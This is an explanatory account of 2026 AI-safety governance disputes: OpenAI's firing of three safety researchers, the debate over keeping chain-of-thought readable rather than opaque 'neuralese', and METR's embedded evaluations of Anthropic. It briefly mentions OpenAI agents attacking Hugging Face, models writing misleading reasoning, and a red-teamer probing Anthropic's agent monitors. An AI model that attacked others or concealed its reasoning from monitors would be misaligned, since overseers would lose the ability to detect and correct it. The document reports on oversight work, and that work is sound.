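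## OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff, 2026

Tomek Korbak, who had feared that METR would see too little, became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

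The two sides agree that OpenAI was investigating a leak, that Korbak and Balesni had exchanged messages with an outside researcher on Signal, and that Wang had opened an e-mail addressed to an executive. They disagree about whether any of this broke a clear rule and whether it was the reason the three lost their jobs.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought as it works through a problem before answering. Developers adopted the method because it improved results in mathematics and programming, but it also let people read, in ordinary language, some of how a model reached its answer. METR's investigators used these chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

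Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 position paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group claimed only that a model's written reasoning offers a "rare glimpse" of its decisions, since the model can leave things out or write something misleading.

Developers have a technical reason to give up readable reasoning. When a model reasons in words, the result of each step goes back into the model as a single token, which is a word or part of a word. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information. Inside the model, the same step exists as a list of several thousand numbers, which can in principle hold thousands of times as much. A developer could feed those numbers straight into the next step. The model might then reason more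 efficiently, but people could no longer read most of its reasoning. Researchers call this unreadable form of reasoning neuralese.

In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models, according to the Wall Street Journal, republished by Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

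Balesni wanted an industry-wide agreement, because a company that gave up opaque designs on its own might fall behind. But he could hardly ask competitors to give up a kind of design without describing it, at least in general terms, and OpenAI treats its model designs as some of its most valuable secrets. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

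The three also wanted outside evaluators to see more, which Korbak had argued for during METR's inquiry. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she helped run the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits Wang with coining "pacing", the term used in the July open letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

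### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Korbak had been helping OpenAI find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

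Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

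About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported them the same day, at first without naming the researchers. Representative Greg Casar responded that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. He promised to send the company a demand for transparency, but no answer appears to be public.

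Leaking Astra's design to The Information, giving confidential material to Greenblatt or METR, and using an unapproved channel without revealing any secret are three separate accusations. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three dismissed employees of being The Information's source, and they deny it. Greenblatt says he never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

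### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other company oversight bodies. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to keep letting its researchers discuss safety openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is" if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal.

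Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or done wrong, or when. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni recalled hearing that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. In posts quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he denied this and invited OpenAI to write to the three fired employees with specific concerns. He expected it would not, "because our firing was pretextual".

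OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, the company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

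OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and a research leader had told staff the same in a memo the day before the letter became public. These statements are weak evidence of the motive for the dismissals, because a company could hardly have announced that it opposed open discussion. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argued that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and would need to show its good faith through actions that required more sacrifice.

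### The e-mail Wang opened

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, she had once needed the access for her work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, but the company had not. In September she mistakenly opened a sensitive message to the executive. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody its contents.

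OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself. She may have meant that OpenAI blamed Wang for how she used it. But if Wang's account is complete, she only opened a message and reported the mistake. OpenAI hasn't publicly said which part of her account is wrong or what it leaves out.

The most important word here is "repeatedly." OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes, which would include one accidental click, but repeatedly reading an executive's private messages would be a serious breach at any company. Mail systems often record which account opened a message and when, so OpenAI may be able to tell which happened, even though outsiders can't.

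### How strong is each case?

OpenAI had good reasons to take a leak seriously, because competitors and foreign governments would like to know its designs. The Free Press Journal reported that, a few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities had arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. Working on safety doesn't entitle an employee to decide alone which secrets to disclose.

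Korbak called the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also delete the record an employer would use to check what staff told an outsider. Korbak could also talk to Greenblatt through OpenAI's own Slack, so the company could reasonably ask why he needed Signal. The deletions don't prove a leak, and they may have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

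There is also evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism from these people. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. After he complained about the limits on METR's access, OpenAI put him on the team that worked with METR. It probably would not have given him that job if it had only wanted to silence him.

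But a company may accept harsh opinions and still resent contact with outsiders, who can obtain evidence and publish it. Korbak's work on METR's inquiry helped produce a report that embarrassed OpenAI far more than his posts had. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Their letter added that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

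The researchers' best point is that nobody gave them written charges. OpenAI's reasons for keeping the details from the public don't apply to the people it accused, who already knew what they had said and to whom. They can now make only general denials, whereas a written charge would have let them show they had authorisation, admit a mistake or explain a misunderstanding.

Their claim to authorisation is also incomplete, because permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt may not have covered every document, channel or design detail. Balesni removed what he considered secret, but OpenAI may have considered other details secret too. He could therefore have broken a policy in good faith, in which case the dispute would depend on how clear the policy was.

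### What would prove a pretext

In much of the United States, including California, an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. In many employment cases, courts follow three steps the Supreme Court set out in McDonnell Douglas v. Green in 1973. The employee presents facts that suggest an unlawful motive, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the employee must then show that this reason is a pretext. The last step is difficult for the employee because the employer holds most of the records. Whether any whistleblower statute covers the facts at OpenAI is a separate question.

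An employer can use a real breach of the rules as a pretext for dismissal. Suppose 40 employees broke a rule by using Signal for work, and OpenAI dismissed only the three who had annoyed its leaders. The breach alone would not explain those dismissals, because the other 37 kept their jobs. The breach is a pretext if OpenAI would have kept someone who did the same things but had never criticised it.

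| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Written charges | A document from before 1 October naming the information, the recipient and the rule | No such document, or one written after the letter appeared |
| Comparable breaches | Less outspoken staff lost their jobs for similar conduct | Others did the same and received a warning or nothing |
| Who decided | People with no stake in the disputes over monitoring and METR's access | An executive whom the three had opposed |
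| Timing | Nobody proposed dismissing them until investigators found the breaches | Managers discussed removing them before the leak |
| Authorisation | Written limits that the researchers exceeded | Messages approving the contacts OpenAI later objected to |

It would probably reveal the most to compare what the dismissed staff and other employees had each done with what happened to them. OpenAI's security team questioned some of those other employees too, but the comparison would also have to include people it never questioned, since a search of only critics' phones would miss violations by anyone else.

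Timing is limited evidence of why the three were dismissed. A safety researcher may raise a concern every few weeks as part of the job, so a dismissal on almost any date will closely follow one. The three had been pressing their case for months, and OpenAI acted soon after a leak investigation, which fits the company's account slightly better. But an investigation may also give managers an excuse for dismissals they already wanted. Only messages from before September could show whether that happened.

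The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, has published no report on whether the investigation file contained a specific charge and consistent penalties. Its members could read the file in confidence and report on both points without revealing any secret or publishing anyone's messages.

A court could also order OpenAI to produce the records, but the three do not appear to have sued. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, could reveal internal messages from the same summer, although the case doesn't depend on the dismissals. The state already accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

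### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked on safety for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited The Information's report that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had conducted an internal investigation before the dismissals, but that it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

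Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had shared it six months before his dismissal, according to *OpenAI #8*. The delay might mean that something else prompted OpenAI to act, or that the company found the document late.

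Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him, because of his security memo to the board. That would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation, of a kind Korbak and Balesni lack. But it rests on his word, and OpenAI denies the connection.

Thezvi suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, since giving him an explicit reason had made the company look worse. That is speculation, but an employer that explains a dismissal frankly does give the employee evidence to use against it, so a cautious employer may say as little as possible, even when its reasons are good.

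The other dispute concerned Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI denies that her departure was related to the issues she had raised.

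Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister within weeks of her objections to adult mode, which included concerns about child safety. They use the case to argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove. It is hard to prove, but they also present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing, which assumes more than the evidence shows. If the male employee complained, he was entitled to have OpenAI take his complaint seriously, whatever Beiermeister thought about adult mode.

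Her case is in one way easier to investigate than those of Korbak and Balesni. An independent investigator could ask whether she treated a colleague unfairly without deciding who was right about adult mode. The two researchers' alleged misconduct took place in the same conversations as their safety work, so an investigator would have to decide which parts OpenAI had allowed.

Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, wrote after the 2026 dismissals that the company has a pattern of giving vague explanations and expecting people to forget. Repeated disputes of this kind justify some suspicion, though they aren't independent proof of one another. OpenAI has employed many outspoken safety researchers, and reporters take more interest when the company dismisses one of them than when it dismisses a salesperson for the same breach.

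### Leak-tracing tools and subpoenas

AIWI says that OpenAI built its own software for tracing leaks, which uses internal Slack messages and e-mail to identify who could have seen the leaked material. Like AIWI's other anonymous cases, this remains an allegation, and nobody has publicly linked such a tool to the September 2026 investigation. If the software works as AIWI describes, it can show who had access to the material but not who leaked it. Safety staff might be suspected unusually often because they have to read widely to investigate incidents.

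AIWI also says that OpenAI issued subpoenas against nonprofit critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had reason to ask about Encode's funding because Encode had supported Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies in litigation often demand documents from outsiders, but a small nonprofit may find even a legitimate subpoena expensive and frightening.

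Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, mildly criticized the subpoenas in public, writing that they did not "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. OpenAI kept him and later made him its chief futurist.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees rarely confirm their fear in public. But their fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because colleagues don't know what the three did.

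Suppose an employee thinks the dismissals are equally likely to have been retaliation or a justified penalty. She estimates her chance of losing her job for speaking up at 18% if they were retaliation and 2% if they were justified, or 10% overall. If she has $1 million to lose and a 20% chance of changing the decision, the benefit of changing it has to exceed $500,000 to justify speaking up. If she were sure the dismissals were justified, it would only have to exceed $100,000. Even if they were justified, the threshold stays at $500,000 until she learns that.

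Even an employee who trusts OpenAI completely has a reason to be careful. If she can't tell which messages or channels broke the policy, she may break it by accident. If she puts that risk at 5%, adding it to the original 2% raises the threshold to $350,000. The easiest way to avoid the risk is to talk to outside evaluators only when she has to, but they would then lose the informal explanations that help them know what to ask for.

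OpenAI could reduce the second fear without discussing the three, by publishing rules on which channels staff may use with evaluators, what they may share, and whom to ask when unsure. To reduce the first, it would need someone employees trust to look at the evidence. Privacy is a reason to limit who sees that evidence, especially if it concerns other employees, but hardly a reason to keep it from everyone outside management.

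On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This was evidence against the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to abandon outside review. But all three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and said none of them had a good answer.

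According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Approved meetings should make it safer for staff to answer an assessor's questions, but an employee who knows about a problem the assessors haven't asked about still has to decide whether to mention it.

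## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, autumn 2026

A month before OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors, Anthropic offered one of them, METR, considerably more freedom. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could publish their findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic could not veto publication.

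Three weeks later METR published two reports on Anthropic. The reports came out of an earlier agreement with much weaker terms than the new arrangement, and Anthropic used the earlier terms to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### From an essay to an office

In an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One of his proposals was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

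Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February on the grounds that a company stopping alone would fall behind. Admitting evaluators doesn't have that drawback. It might also make a joint slowdown more feasible, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if outsiders can tell who is breaking it.

The terms sought in the negotiations were less generous than those in the essay. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites one person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about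 redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's terms largely meet these requests. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Encouragement is weaker than a guaranteed private interview, but an employee who talks to METR can at least point to the company's announcement if a manager later objects.

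### Three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as employees.

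SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Building trust in stages is sensible, particularly with information about weapons, but it gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in a review that it can't publish without Anthropic's permission.

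CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) are off limits even to METR. A shorter Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same three categories as material Anthropic may redact. Both could be true, since people with wide access to a company's systems will occasionally come across material they weren't meant to see.

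The exclusion for legal privilege could matter most. Researchers at Meta said lawyers reviewed their plans and findings at every stage. If Anthropic sent a troubling safety result through its legal department, the company might claim METR had no right to see it. Nobody has accused Anthropic of doing this, but the terms would be safer if they stated that the exclusion covers legal advice and not the research the advice is about.

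The two arrangements at Anthropic differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the pilot in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

| | OpenAI's monitoring pilot | Anthropic's research-speed review | Anthropic's embedded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people | Six METR staff |
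| Duration | Three weeks | Eleven weeks | Began in October |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Internal data and about 15 interviews, apart from a few items Anthropic thought too sensitive | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Publication | A broad summary | Conclusions, with whatever evidence Anthropic left in | METR's own assessments, without approval |
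| Redaction | OpenAI could redact before publication | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can redact only narrow categories |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR said that OpenAI had removed findings, but could not independently disclose them | METR could say whether its findings depended on them | METR can dispute them in public |

### How fast Anthropic is moving

The research-speed review ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, because if models help build better models, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

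METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates METR reached with different data and methods.

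| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one, at an estimated 1.9 times the old rate. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the random error in one method. Other reasonable methods give estimates as low as 1.1, which is almost no acceleration.

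METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the doubling.

METR could not have reached its estimate from public information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the acceleration shows up most clearly in three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. As thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher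 because it includes the newer models.

The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, 80% of the increase comes from AI, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed.

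Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In a hypothetical 100-day project split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments, coding 12 times faster would shorten the project to about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast overall.

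METR found no obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was likely to stop this progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of those obstacles, which would have helped other researchers look for mistakes.

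METR's staff had not expected an acceleration this large, and some who worked on the project still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. This is mildly reassuring, since people who change their minds reluctantly are less likely to have found only what they were looking for.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares Anthropic's public statements with what the company knew privately. Anthropic had published the Risk Report in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

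In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

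Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, because it was consistent with the company's best estimate. But readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some way below the threshold, when its own analysts couldn't rule out that the company was above it. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public version of a careful sentence was slightly more reassuring than the private one, and someone outside the company noticed because she could read both. This is closer to the first example, in which the tester's manager described a fault as some issues in edge cases, than to the buried research that Meta's researchers described, since Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the discrepancy.

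It was also METR's second disagreement with Anthropic on this subject. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of the February Risk Report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

The dispute has practical consequences because some of Anthropic's duties under its safety framework depend on a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that, based on her reading of the framework and her colleagues' findings, Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy.

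### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. METR disclosed this at the top of the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

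Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that they made METR's conclusions harder to check. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He thought the decision was right, though Anthropic was still weighing the arguments.

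This is a better reason than most companies have for withholding research. If the danger is that AI development is going too fast, publishing how to speed it up could make the danger worse. But the same details are also valuable trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern.

Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued that talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims was premature. Most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. She thinks investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and need to trust only that the investigators aren't lying.

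Cotra gives three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they rarely share in private because of legal and competitive obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will be able to tell.

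The November report is a difficult case for her argument because details that help a competitor copy a safety method can also help it build models faster. But the two kinds of information can often be separated, since describing how Anthropic monitors its agents mainly helps others to be careful, while describing what improved its training mainly helps them to catch up. Her third benefit doesn't depend on informing competitors, because a few scientists without ties to any developer could read the full report in confidence and publish their opinion of METR's reasoning.

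Anthropic could also release some of the evidence later, once competitors had made the same discoveries and the details had lost most of their value. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack comes closer to Cotra's ideal. Cotra, who was one of the investigators, wrote that a careful reader of the report could interpret the events about as well as she could.

How Anthropic applies the October terms will show how much it has changed its mind about such evidence. The terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and a graph of how fast Anthropic's models are improving fits none of these. If Anthropic removes similar material from METR's next report, METR can object publicly.

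### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for assessing companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the November work. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every tie, because the money and people in AI safety come from a small community. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. A four-year-old grant to a parent organisation is weak evidence about METR's judgement today, but a bank's auditor would be expected to disclose a tie like this.

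Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. This rule matters more with a share sale approaching, and it should also cover shares in competitors. Someone who left OpenAI with vested shares, for example, might gain if a harsh report damaged Anthropic. To make such conflicts visible, evaluators could publish which of their staff hold shares in any AI developer.

People also move between the companies and their evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she led METR, and Tom Cunningham joined METR after leaving OpenAI's economics team. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such moves help evaluators, because someone who has trained large models knows where a company might hide a problem or fail to notice one. But an evaluator may also be assessing former colleagues or a future employer. Bank and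 drug regulators face the same difficulty, and some limit it by making officials wait before joining a company they supervised.

Critics worry most about METR's dependence on access. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and assigns them to tiers. For METR's industry-wide report earlier in the year, companies had no right to approve publication, but METR allowed each of them to withdraw silently before the report included its non-public information. A company that disliked the direction of the work could have done so. In the November review, METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analysed data and commented on the results. They probably knew the subject better than anyone, so they were the most useful guides, but they were also the people most able to steer the inquiry unintentionally.

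METR's record is the best evidence against capture. It criticised Anthropic's Risk Reports twice in 2026. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have published less. Still, Anthropic could accept these criticisms without much harm to its business. Even the finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed, which alarmed people worried about safety, was not obviously bad news for a company about to sell shares. A finding that Anthropic should delay its most profitable model would be a harder test.

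### Can six people do it?

Anthropic compared the October arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades. METR's staff would have to read training records, incident reports and internal reviews while designing their own tests, and Krell expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up.

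He is right if an audit means a general assurance that a company is safe. If six people can read a random 5% of the important documents, and one document describes a serious problem, they have a 95% chance of missing it. Twelve people would still have a 90% chance of missing it.

Evaluators can choose what to read based on specific questions. The equivalent of two and a half people found a discrepancy in Anthropic's August Risk Report by asking a few such questions and knowing which figures would answer them. Employees can also tell evaluators where to look. One engineer who points them to a particular incident report may help more than several extra evaluators would, so the value of embedded access depends partly on whether staff feel safe enough to volunteer such information.

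Krell himself preferred the arrangement to none. He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable and, until then, to treat the findings as those of a pilot. That seems fair, provided METR says clearly which parts of the company it has not examined.

### Who can require a review

Anthropic chose to admit METR. On 29 September 2026, it had signed an accord at the White House with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI that includes independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Companies may honour it anyway, since breaking a public promise to a president is embarrassing. But the accord lets them set the important terms, including who evaluates them and what the evaluators may publish, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to choose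 weak terms.

State legislators have taken up what a voluntary accord can't guarantee. Illinois's SB 315 requires the AI developers it covers to have outside audits, so a company can't cancel them when they become inconvenient. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. The registry could show who is auditing whom and expose conflicts of interest, if it collects that information, but it doesn't by itself require any company to hire an auditor.

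If a law required audits but let companies pick a friendly auditor, withhold whatever they considered sensitive and keep the result private, it would produce less public knowledge than METR's voluntary work at Anthropic has. To improve on that work, a law would need to give auditors a right to the records they ask for, protect them from losing the job over an unwelcome finding, and let someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions.

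The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would override state audit requirements. There is a respectable argument for a single national rule, because the same model is sold everywhere and a dozen slightly different audits would take up the time of already scarce evaluators. The argument holds only if the national rule is at least as demanding as the state rules. If Congress removed the state requirements without a comparable replacement, outside review would again depend on the companies' consent.

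Congress can see the evidence that Anthropic removed without passing a new law. Thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thought legislators should ask for METR's full report. A committee could read all 100 pages in closed session with expert advisers, then tell the public whether the removed evidence supports METR's conclusions.

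## Formal dissent channels and dissent records

METR's evaluators can read many of Anthropic's internal files, but an objection to a decision will appear in them only if someone writes it down, and often nobody does. An engineer may object in a meeting, and a year later nobody can establish what harm she predicted or how her managers answered.

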